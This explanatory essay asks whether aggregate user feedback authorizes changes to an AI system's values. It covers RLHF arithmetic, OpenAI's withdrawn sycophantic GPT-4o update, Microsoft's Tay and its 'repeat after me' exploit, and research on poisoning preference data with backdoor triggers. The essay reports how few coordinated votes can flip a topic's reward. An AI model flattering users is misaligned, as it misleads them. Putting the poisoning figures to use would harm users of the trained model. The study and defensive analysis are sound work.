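# Coordinated and adversarial user feedback, and whether aggregate feedback is a mandate to change an AI system's values

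## How does user feedback change an AI system, and why might the result be called a mandate?

User feedback is information that people give an AI developer about a system while they use it. It can be deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, or implicit in behaviour, such as how often a person comes back. The developers of chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT collect this feedback from very many people and use it, along with other material, to retrain the model. Retraining can change the model's values in the sense that it may refuse more or fewer requests, flatter users more or less, or contradict them more readily.

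Aggregate feedback is the combined ratings, comparisons and behavioural signals from many users that a developer uses in training. A mandate is a group's authorization that entitles, and perhaps obliges, someone to act on it. The mandate claim is that aggregate feedback authorizes the changes to an AI system's values that result from training on it. One objection is that groups can coordinate their ratings and one person can pose as hundreds of users. How much this weakens the claim depends on how ratings affect the model and on exactly what the claim asserts.

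### From a rating to a retrained model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. At that stage, it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of an untuned model that receives the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with other politicians, unrelated dates and scraps of web text. A model that has had further training gives the name, adds his years in office and stops.

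Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a large part of that further training. Lambert describes it in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Next it collects human preferences and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally it has the language model write answers, scores these with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

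The raw material is usually a pair. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks one, and the developer stores the prompt with the chosen and the rejected answer. Most reward models turn such pairs into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. If each answer has a score r, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

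The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a rater is to pick A, and if the scores are equal, either choice is equally likely. A lead of one point gives A about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. The developer knows the raters' choices but not the scores, so it adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the developer tries to reduce −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

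In the simplest case, 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by the logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. Thirty more votes for B cut the lead to about 0.15, whether they come from thirty new people or from one person with thirty accounts. The scores also have no zero point. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so they show that A got more votes than B but not whether either answer was good.

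A real reward model is itself a language model with a small addition that outputs a single number, so it can score answers nobody has rated. This lets a few ratings influence the scores of many other answers, but it also makes the method fragile, because the score only approximates what people want and a language model can learn to earn high scores without providing it. Some developers skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs to adjust the language model directly, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

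A thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to a rejected one. A developer can still use it, for instance by training a model to predict how likely an answer is to earn a thumbs-up and using that prediction as a reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as one of several reward signals. Others concern correctness, safety and fit with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

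OpenAI wrote that document after an update went wrong. In April 2025 it prepared a new version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and among other changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward signal. The new version did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. Within days, OpenAI concluded that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging them into impulsive acts, and on 28 April it began to restore the old version. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The feedback came from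 ordinary users, and OpenAI's account mentions no organized campaign.

### Batches and conversations

OpenAI groups changes to ChatGPT into what it calls mainline updates, and it released five major ones for GPT-4o in roughly a year. Between updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so user ratings do not change the model as they arrive.

What a user writes in a conversation does affect the rest of that conversation, because the model processes the earlier messages before it produces the next one. Memory features and custom instructions carry some of this over into the same person's later conversations. None of it reaches anybody else. A user who tells ChatGPT to stop flattering has changed the product for one person and needs no one's permission. A thumbs-down, after the developer has mixed it with a great many others, may help to change the product for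 everyone, and only there does the question of a mandate arise. (Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that was posting abuse within a day of its launch in 2016, often serves as the warning against letting the public teach a system without such a delay.)

In batch retraining, people at the company decide which signals to include, how heavily to weigh them and whether to release the model. Feedback therefore never changes the model's values automatically, and the developer cannot describe the change as something users did on their own.

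A single decision of this kind can now affect a very large public, since more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI moved everyone on its free and cheapest plans at once to a version that writes shorter and less flattering answers, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported. The new version also made more factual errors than the one from three weeks before, on all six of OpenAI's measures.

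### The mandate claim as an argument

In its strongest form the claim runs as follows.

1. A widely used model must have some default behaviour, and every default favours some values over others.
2. The people who use the model have a better claim to settle its defaults than the developer's staff have.
3. Ratings, comparisons and behavioural signals express what users want from the model.
4. Training combines these signals into a result that reflects the users as a body.
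5. When a body of people expresses its will through a channel open to all its members, whoever carries out the result acts with their authorization.

Therefore a developer that changes a model's values by training on aggregate feedback has its users' authorization to do so.

There are good reasons to call aggregate user feedback a mandate. A developer that ignores its users is still not neutral, because the choice of values then falls to its own employees. Rating an answer takes a second and requires no interest in policy, so people who would never attend a consultation take part. Raters also respond to answers to questions they actually had, which arguably shows what they care about better than their opinions of abstract principles do. Far more people can give ratings than could sit on any citizens' panel.

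The argument for a mandate is weak because users can want something without authorizing it. A shop that studies its sales figures learns what its customers want, but the customers have not instructed it to do anything. Calling aggregate feedback a mandate assumes that rating an answer resembles voting. If it resembles buying, the feedback is market research, however accurate.

### How far developers assert it

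Developers seldom claim outright that user feedback is a mandate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest in September 2025, when the broadcaster Tucker Carlson pressed him on whose morality ChatGPT follows. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), Altman replied that the model should reflect the "collective moral view of that user base", and that his job was to make sure it accurately reflected the preferences of its users for now and of humanity eventually.

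Altman had gone further in one respect that April, on stage at the TED conference. The host, Chris Anderson, asked whether he would attend a small summit of experts to agree on safety limits. Altman said he cared more about "what our hundreds of millions of users want as a whole", according to another transcript from The Singju Post, and added that AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn their collective preference. As an example, he said OpenAI had loosened the limits on its image generator because the people in the room had misjudged what users wanted, and because it could not point to any real-world harm. Anderson objected that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have a long record of unintended consequences, and that those people may not see where the next step leads. Altman replied that a hundred people in a room have the same record, and that AI might help users think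 through the effects of what they ask for. VentureBeat saw the loosened limits as a possible sign of a broader move towards user control.

The image generator is the clearest case of users' wishes being used to justify a change in values. Even there, Altman attached a condition about harm, and he evidently expected the company to judge whether it was met. He told Carlson more bluntly that he or the board could overrule any such decision, and that he was the person to hold accountable. Fortune (2025) likewise reported from the interview that philosophers and ethicists informed the rules, while Altman and the board had the final say. Because the company can set aside users' authorization at will, that authorization at most entitles the company to make a change and does not oblige it to.

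OpenAI's written statements are even more cautious. After the failed GPT-4o update, the company said it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a broad set of internal staff approve changes to the Model Spec, with public feedback as one input. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone, but he does not present product ratings as such a process.

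When OpenAI wanted to make its rules more legitimate, it ran a separate study, which would have added little if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already carried a mandate. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, had them rank four possible answers to prompts on value-laden subjects, and asked for their reasons. It turned disagreements with the Model Spec into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It acknowledged that requiring participants to read English had skewed the sample, and that it had not gone back to them to check the final proposals.

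The claim of a mandate appears mostly in companies' statements that they listened to users. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* introduces a warmer default personality with the words "We heard clearly from users". Entrepreneur quotes a company post about a later model, GPT‑5.3 Instant, that opens by telling users their feedback had come through "loud and clear". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes fewer refusals and less moralizing to user feedback, as well as a change of tone. In one of its examples, a user wants trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older model explains at length that it will not help anyone hit a real target at that range, then offers general physics. The newer one asks for the arrow's weight. Deciding where to draw that line means weighing a user's convenience against the risk to strangers.

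A company may talk this way and mean only that it looks after its customers, which is fine. But it implicitly claims a mandate when "users asked for it" is its only justification for a change that also affects people who did not ask.

### Six conditions

For the conclusion to follow, aggregate feedback has to meet six conditions.

- Distinct persons: each voice in the total must belong to a different human being, because a mandate comes from a group and one person with a thousand accounts is not a group.
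- Sincere reports: raters must report what they prefer, because a sum of false reports expresses nobody's will.
- Informed raters: raters must know roughly what they are deciding, because people cannot authorize a change they have no idea they are making.
- Representation of those affected: the raters must stand for the people who will live with the result, because a group cannot give away a say that belongs to others.
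- A fair rule of combination: the method of adding up must treat people even-handedly, because different rules can draw different results from the same ratings.
- A result that can be contested: people must be able to object and have the change reversed, because an authorization that nobody can withdraw is hard to tell from simple power.

No election fully meets all of these conditions, and a defender of the claim may reasonably ask for a tolerable approximation. But RLHF starts further from the ideal than an election does. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare it with the standard setting of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences into decisions. In that setting, a fixed set of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates, and a known rule picks a winner. In RLHF, the possible answers are endless, each rater sees only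 a handful of them, and the raters may not resemble the wider population. The output is a function that scores answers nobody has seen. So, unlike a voter who knows which candidate they are choosing, someone who prefers a gentler answer about a bad business plan may also be helping to settle how the model talks to a stranger about medication.

Dai and Fleisig expect insincere reports to matter less here than in an election, because there are so many alternatives and the result is a scoring function instead of a single winner. Their argument is about individual raters acting strategically, so it is less reassuring about groups acting together. Campaigns and fake accounts most directly affect two of the six conditions, that raters are distinct people and that their reports are sincere. The other four can fail even when every rater is real and honest.

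### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a rating can authorize anything also depends on what the developer takes it to be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that human judgments can play in training. Coyne writes about recruited annotators, but a developer can give its users' ratings the same roles.

Raters may only be applying the designers' own view to more cases than the designers have time to judge. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. If designers think such a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason not to overrule the rater.

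Raters may instead supply evidence, which gives the designers a reason to believe something about a fact (is this dosage correct?) or about a community's views (do people here find this word offensive?). Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational, but they aren't disobeying the raters. Researchers at Anthropic largely treated feedback as evidence in an early project, where they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves in the hope that a varied crowd would judge wisely.

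Finally, raters may have authority, in which case their judgment gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, whether or not it is correct. Coyne doubts that a single annotator could have this authority. A group might, as a kind of miniature legislature, if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the organization has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

| What a rating is | Whom to choose as raters | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
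|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' view | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | A single verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Look for agreement among raters | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Agreement is no test, since views differ | Keep the proportions on each side |
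| Authority | A random, representative sample | Agreement is no test | By a fair rule; majority rule is one starting point |

User feedback is a mandate only if the people giving it have authority over the decision. If their feedback merely extends the designers' own judgment, it cannot authorize the designers to act. If it is evidence, whoever reads it still makes the decision, even if it comes from a flawless survey of every user. Coyne argues that raters could have independent authority even though the developer designs the process and can dismiss them, because governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance, and a developer could do the same.

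One test of that answer is what the developer does when the ratings conflict with its own judgment. In April 2025, users who tried the new GPT-4o rated it favourably, but OpenAI withdrew the model within a week because it judged the behaviour bad. This was sensible if ratings are evidence, because better evidence had come in, but if they are an exercise of authority, OpenAI overruled users who had the right to decide. Few people would say that it wronged its users, which suggests that most of us also regard thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as evidence.

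Coyne considers it inconsistent to treat raters as both an authority and an extension of the designers, since choosing or correcting raters so that they agree with the designers destroys the independence their authority would require. A developer that publicly describes raters in one role but uses them in another also invites what Coyne calls responsibility laundering, in which blame appears to pass to the raters while the developer keeps control. The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people obey a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because of how the jurors were selected.

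Not every change needs a mandate. Coyne would leave tone largely to the company, which has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, and would require authorization only for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. On that view, GPT-5.1's warmth needs no authorization, and the mandate claim matters most for refusals, contested politics and risks to third parties.

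Users' ratings also fit the role of authority awkwardly because a thumbs-down button comes with no written instruction. Coyne points out that the wording of an instruction steers raters towards one role or another: "Which best fits company policy?" leads them to extend the policy, while "Should the system be able to produce this?" leads them to make a decision. Someone who presses thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, rude, or true but unwelcome. The button doesn't supply the missing authority, though a defender of the claim that feedback is a mandate might look for it elsewhere, such as in the tacit consent of people who keep using the product.

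### Kinds of conduct behind a rating

Suppose a chatbot warns people against drinking raw milk, and its ratings on the subject begin to fall. The drop could come from sincere users acting independently, as people who drink raw milk see the warning, dislike it and say so.

The fall could also come from coordinated feedback, in which people agree to push the system in one direction. An association of raw-milk producers might organize openly, asking its members in a public newsletter to mark such answers down. The members are real people, most of them probably believe the ratings they give, and anyone can find out about the campaign. Or the association might organize secretly, through a private group or with payments, so that the ratings look spontaneous. Some participants will believe the ratings they give, while others will rate as told. Brigading, in which a group rates or comments in large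 numbers to change a result, can be open or secret.

Multiple accounts and bots are different because they make the number of people giving feedback look larger than it is. A single producer might run five hundred accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants.

Feedback poisoning is the supply of ratings or preference data in order to plant a behaviour in the trained model, such as praising one dairy whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The individual ratings need not express any opinion about milk. In practice these kinds of conduct overlap. A poisoner may use bots, and an open campaign may attract people who join it under several names. A developer that only counts thumbs-down ratings may see the same number in every case.

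## What happened to Microsoft's Tay, and what does it show?

Tay is the standard example of users turning a chatbot against its maker's intentions. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist abuse on Twitter. People who studied its tweets disagree about whether users changed what Tay had learned or mostly got it to repeat their own words, though it is still widely treated as a case of poisoned training data. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) puts it first in a list of real-world examples. If Tay was only repeating users' words, there was hardly any aggregate feedback that could count as a mandate to change its values.

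### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team built Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, to talk with people aged 18 to 24 in the United States. It ran on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Its engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and on material by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft called Tay an experiment in "conversational understanding" and told the public that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its language to particular people. Microsoft had reason to be hopeful, because a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, already had millions of users in China.

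Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed what happened next on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), using posts from Twitter and the message board 4chan. At 11:00 on launch day, a thread about Tay appeared on /pol/, a section of 4chan whose anonymous users enjoy provoking outsiders. For nearly six hours they baited Tay more or less at random, and Thomas found no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the person wrote next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on /pol/, with proof that the trick worked.

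BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an antisemitic remark from Tay, was refused, and then got it by using the command. Users of 8chan, a similar board, joined in, as did people who had just noticed what was happening. Some instead sent Tay photographs of Hitler, exploiting a picture game in which it could circle a face and add a caption.

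Tay's tweets came to include Holocaust denial, praise for Hitler, conspiracy theories and abuse of women and minorities. One insulted Zoë Quinn, a game developer who was already a target of online harassment. Tay signed off shortly after midnight, having posted between 93,000 and 96,000 tweets. That was roughly a hundred a minute, too many for anyone to review as they appeared. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* (2016) reported that on 24 March Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets and blocked users who had provoked them.

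On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized in Microsoft's blog post *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this attack, and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He did not explain what the vulnerability was, as BBC's *Tay* noted at the time. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter five days later during a test and soon withdrew it again.

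### Echo, learning or old data

Lee's description is equally consistent with an attack that changed Tay's language for everyone and with a great many people using the same trick to make Tay repeat what they said.

In the first version of his post, Thomas wrote that the command had poisoned Tay, because the dictated text had entered its language system and Tay could reuse it later. He then searched Tay's later tweets for dictated phrases, found no evidence of any, and withdrew the claim in an update. He now thought that Tay had repeated the text only right after the command, and that users had spread the results through retweets and screenshots. He thought the command was too blunt to have come from conversational software, and guessed that engineers had written it as a fixed rule for their own testing and forgotten to remove it. Tay did have other fixed rules, including a stock response to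 questions about Gamergate, the harassment campaign that had targeted Quinn.

In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas thought Tay's "repeat after me" command came from ALICE, a free library of chatbot rules. His evidence is weaker than the title suggests. When he tried a public version of ALICE, it echoed his text in response to "repeat this", but answered "repeat after me" with only three dots. The test shows that older chatbots had similar commands, but not whether Tay used ALICE. Thomas called his conclusion an inference and acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code.

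Davi Ottenheimer, whose posts had first alerted Thomas to the command, was much more certain. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), he wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and that the objectionable ones were "almost always dictation". He wrote that attackers took screenshots of only the last message, which hid the command. This is a plausible account of how dictated tweets came to look like a change in Tay's views. But Ottenheimer posted only a small, non-random sample, and he presented Thomas's inference as scientific proof.

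BuzzFeed News reached the opposite conclusion, that Tay had learned hate speech and then produced it unprompted. IEEE Spectrum agreed three years later. So does MITRE, an American non-profit research organization that catalogues attacks on AI systems. According to its entry on Tay, users skewed the training data through "repeat after me", which is very close to the claim that Thomas made and took back.

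The best evidence that Tay was learning is that it sometimes said offensive things nobody had dictated. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had written, but some of the stranger ones were not. In an otherwise dull exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and got a nonsensical reply linking him to Hitler. Tay also made both an admiring and a contemptuous comment about the same transgender celebrity, neither of them dictated. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay responded to the writer's teasing about its taste in pop singers with a remark about sexual violence.

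So the command does not explain everything, but users may not have taught Tay the rest, because the language may have been there before launch. The blogger Smerity argues for this in *TayAndYou*, pointing to an apparently witty reply that duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity suspects that many of the most discussed replies were near-copies of old posts, and thinks it possible that Tay did not learn from its conversations at all. Thomas likewise read the reply about Gervais as an ordinary mistake by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text.

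With a full record of the day, one could tell these accounts apart, since each predicts a different pattern.

| Account | When offensive replies appear | What their wording matches |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Immediately after the command | The message just sent |
| Learning from users | More and more often, even to people who wrote nothing offensive | Phrases that other users sent that day |
| Old training data | From the first hour, at a fairly steady rate | Posts written before 23 March |

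Checking these patterns would require complete, timed conversations and a copy of the text that Tay drew on at launch. Microsoft released neither and published no technical account of the failure. Many of the surviving screenshots come from the people who provoked the tweets, and Thomas warned that they could not show whether a command had come just before. He also quoted a developer whose small chatbot had turned racist a day or two after activation. The developer went through the logs and traced the change to a single hateful user. Users can evidently turn a chatbot racist if it learns from conversation, but only Microsoft has the logs that would show whether they did this to Tay. Most likely, users dictated most of the worst tweets and the rest had some other source, which nobody outside the company has established.

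This uncertainty weakens the usual lesson from Tay, that developers should not let a model learn from the public without a delay. A delay helps only if the model is learning. A program that echoes text on command can do so with its parameters frozen, and offensive material in the original training data is present from the start. To prevent those failures, Microsoft would have needed to remove the command and clean the data before launch. (Developers of later public chatbots, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 in 2022, could at least expect hostile users.)

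The uncertainty also affects what Tay can show about the mandate claim. If users dictated the tweets, Microsoft's software never combined different people's feedback, and each tweet expressed at most the wishes of whoever dictated it. If Tay only adapted to individuals, as the plan to tailor its language suggests it might have, a user's abuse shaped only that user's conversations. Tay resembles a model trained on aggregate feedback only if it learned from everyone's messages and applied the result to everyone. Even then, it would have learned from what people wrote to it, not from their ratings of its answers.

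### A mirror of its users

Whatever the mechanism, none of these accounts describes Tay's output as the will of its users, or suggests that Microsoft had a duty to leave the chatbot as users had made it. Lee wrote that the tweets represented neither the company nor the way it had designed Tay. An earlier Microsoft statement, reprinted by The Verge, called some of the responses "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". Microsoft was treating the output as evidence of how people had behaved towards Tay, without giving them any say over what it should become.

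Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, examined 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April. They found two main views. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that humans had corrupted, while others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was slipping out of control. Those who saw a victim often described Tay as a reflection of society. One asked why Microsoft should apologize for merely showing people what they find funny. Neff and Nagy concluded that Twitter users had taken Tay for an objective picture of the social world, although nothing about the technology justified this.

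Neff and Nagy selected tweets by hashtag and sorted them by interpretation, so their study shows that people held these views but not how common the views were. They also say they were not trying to explain why Tay became antisocial.

Calling Tay a mirror does not imply that it had a mandate. In Coyne's terms, a mirror provides evidence about a community, but that evidence is not an instruction. A person who thinks Tay exposed Twitter's racism is more likely to want Twitter to change than to want a racist chatbot.

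Tay's tweets don't prove that most of its users were racists. Tay's Chinese counterpart, XiaoIce, ran on similar technology without any comparable scandal. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, pointed to censorship as a reason, since the authorities would probably have stopped anyone who tried the same thing with XiaoIce. XiaoIce's inoffensive output may therefore reflect who controls the Chinese internet as much as what its users wanted, and it doesn't prove that they expressed themselves freely.

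### Why the tweets carried no authority

The tweets people sent to Tay clearly did not authorize a change in its values, but explaining why is much harder. There are at least four possible reasons: few people may have taken part, they may not have meant what they wrote, they coordinated, and the results were vile.

Lee's phrase "a subset of people" suggests that few people took part. Tay gained more than 50,000 Twitter followers in its first day, according to MIT Technology Review, but none of the accounts of the incident includes the number of attackers. Even if most of those followers had joined the attack, Microsoft would surely have withdrawn Tay, perhaps sooner. A small number of attackers might explain why the tweets did not represent Tay's users, but it cannot be the only reason Microsoft felt free to discard them.

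The participants' sincerity is just as uncertain. From Thomas's description of /pol/, many of them probably wanted to embarrass a large company and didn't want a racist chatbot for its own sake. Others may have been serious. Neff and Nagy mention a user who got Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan that neo-Nazis use as a pledge. Nobody surveyed the attackers, so the proportions are unknown. But even if all of them had been committed racists giving sincere feedback, hardly anyone would think better of the result.

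Lee emphasized the attackers' coordination. They coordinated openly, though anonymously, by sharing instructions on a public board. Accounts from the time describe many people using the same trick rather than one person posing as many, so we can learn little about fake accounts from Tay. If a group of Welsh speakers had agreed on the same kind of board to teach Tay some Welsh greetings, they would have been coordinating too, but few people would have called it an attack. And the developer who found a single hateful user in the logs had much the same problem as Microsoft, even though no coordination was involved.

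That leaves the content, which probably did most to turn people against Tay. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, shut down conversations on certain contentious subjects, including politics and religion, according to IEEE Spectrum. Such a rule applies equally to trolls and sincere users. But if the tweets had no authority solely because of their content, the manipulation is irrelevant, because the same output would have been just as unacceptable if it had come from many honest people acting independently. The company would then be judging the result by its own standards, and a defender of the mandate claim would have to explain what the users' authorization adds. One possible answer is that every legitimate mandate has limits, and that they exclude abuse of other people, such as Quinn, who became a target despite having no part in the attack.

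Lee's statement does not separate these reasons. He wrote that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate "malicious intent that conflicts with our principles and values", a phrase that combines the attackers' motives with the company's standards. He did not need to choose between the reasons, because on 23 March they all supported the same conclusion. Anyone who cites Tay to prove that coordination invalidates a mandate can therefore expect the reply that insincerity or the content invalidated it instead.

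To separate the reasons for rejecting feedback, we need cases where some of them are absent. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which shows that a developer may reject the result of feedback even when there is no known campaign. It doesn't show whether manipulation would cancel a mandate that users had otherwise given. The raw-milk producers' open campaign against a chatbot's warnings is a better test, because most of the producers mean what they say and they abuse nobody. Someone who objects to their campaign has to decide whether the problem is that they acted together, that they are few, or that other people may drink the milk.

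## How much hostile feedback does it take to change a model?

The association of raw-milk producers would seem to have little chance of getting a chatbot to drop its health warning. If the developer collects a million ratings, a few hundred from the association should have little effect. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), training on user feedback is considered low-risk partly because people assume that a very large number of users dilutes the influence of any malicious one.

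The assumption holds for some attacks but not others, depending mostly on how many honest people have also rated what the attackers rated.

### 250 votes in a million

Suppose 400 of the million ratings compare an answer that warns against raw milk with one that doesn't, and the warning wins 300 to 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its best-fitting lead is ln(300/100) = 1.10. The association then adds 250 votes for the answer without the warning. That answer now wins 350 to 300, and the warning's lead falls to ln(300/350) = −0.15.

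The association has supplied about 0.025 percent of all the ratings but 38 percent of the ratings on raw milk, and only the second figure affects the result. The other 999,600 ratings are about poems, spreadsheets and holiday plans, and they don't enter the calculation. (The same arithmetic applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.)

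In fact, 201 votes would have been enough. A group that adds votes needs one more than the existing margin. A group that can alter votes already cast needs about half as many, here 101, because moving a vote from the winner to the loser narrows the margin by two. If 40,000 people had rated the raw-milk answers and split in the same proportions, the association would have needed 20,001 new votes. A large crowd therefore protects a question only if many of its members have rated it.

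The model's answers can change more than the scores do. When the developer trains the language model on these scores, it also penalizes the model for straying too far from where it started, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. The mathematically best compromise is

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start, a lead of 1.10 makes the answer with the warning roughly 60,000 times as likely as the answer without it. After the association votes, the answer without the warning is between four and five times as likely as the one with it, so raters who split 54 to 46 produce a model that omits the warning about 82 percent of the time. Actual training stops short of this optimum but pushes the model toward it.

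The example leaves out the effect that ratings on one subject have on scores for related subjects. In a real reward model, honest ratings of answers about unpasteurized cheese or food poisoning would also influence the scores for raw milk, and might offset the association's votes. Those votes could also change the scores for cheese. Still, attacks on a single subject seem to work. In Entezami and Naseh's *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), reversing the labels on one topic teaches the reward model the wrong preferences about that topic. The attacker in that paper is the company that runs the training platform, so it can alter labels directly without outvoting anyone.

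### Early attacks on preference data

Researchers began testing such attacks on language models in 2023. Many of the attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a secret word.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model's answers longer, which costs customers money where providers charge by length. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to make a secret word unlock harmful answers on any subject. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried the same on models trained with DPO, which uses no reward model. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, planted praise or criticism of names such as Coca Cola and Pfizer. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark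 first released in 2024, ran similar attacks on 22 models to see which were most vulnerable.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | Share of the preference data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels only, but with a view of the whole dataset | 5% | Answers longer than the clean model's for 73% of prompts, against 57% when the attacker reversed labels at random |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the final model | Harmful answers when the prompt contains the trigger |
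| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Entire new comparisons, including the answers | 1–5% | Planted praise or criticism took hold in 18 of 24 attempts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and labels, picked with inside knowledge of the model | 0.5% with a trigger, about 25% without | Harmful answers |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, labels and answers | 3–5% | With a trigger, mentions of a chosen name rose by anything from under 1 to over 80 percentage points, depending on the model |

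Triggers explain much of the spread in these shares. Nobody else's prompts contain the secret word, so an attacker who supplies 0.5 percent of all comparisons supplies every comparison that contains it. Without a trigger, an attacker who wants harmful answers in general has to compete with honest raters on every subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about a quarter of the data to do that when they selected the most influential comparisons, and about half when they selected at random. They call an attack without a trigger impractical. Honest raters therefore offer real protection against attempts to make a model worse in general. The raw-milk campaign falls in between, since it uses no secret word but concerns only one subject.

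Corrupting the reward model doesn't necessarily corrupt the language model trained with it. Rando and Tramèr altered 212 comparisons out of about 42,500, and the reward model then preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. Yet the language model stayed safe until they had altered about 2,100, or 5 percent. They call RLHF "surprisingly robust" and suggest this is because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree, and because an attacker who corrupts the scores still doesn't control what the language model writes in the last stage of training. About 3 percent was enough when the attack concerned a single topic, murder, or when the last stage ran for twice as long.

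Baumgärtner and colleagues found that the last stage can also make an attack much stronger. They had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best one, and trained the language model on those answers. One round doubled the frequency of the planted content in most of their experiments. After three rounds, some models praised the target in at least 95 percent of their answers, including answers to prompts that had nothing to do with it. One of the two datasets they poisoned consisted of public feedback in the form of votes by Reddit users.

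But their attacker also had access to the first stage of training, in which the model learns by imitating good answers. They estimate that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model would probably fail unless the untouched model already mentions the target in more than about 5 percent of its answers. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who can only rate answers, because somebody or something has to produce an answer before ratings can make it more common.

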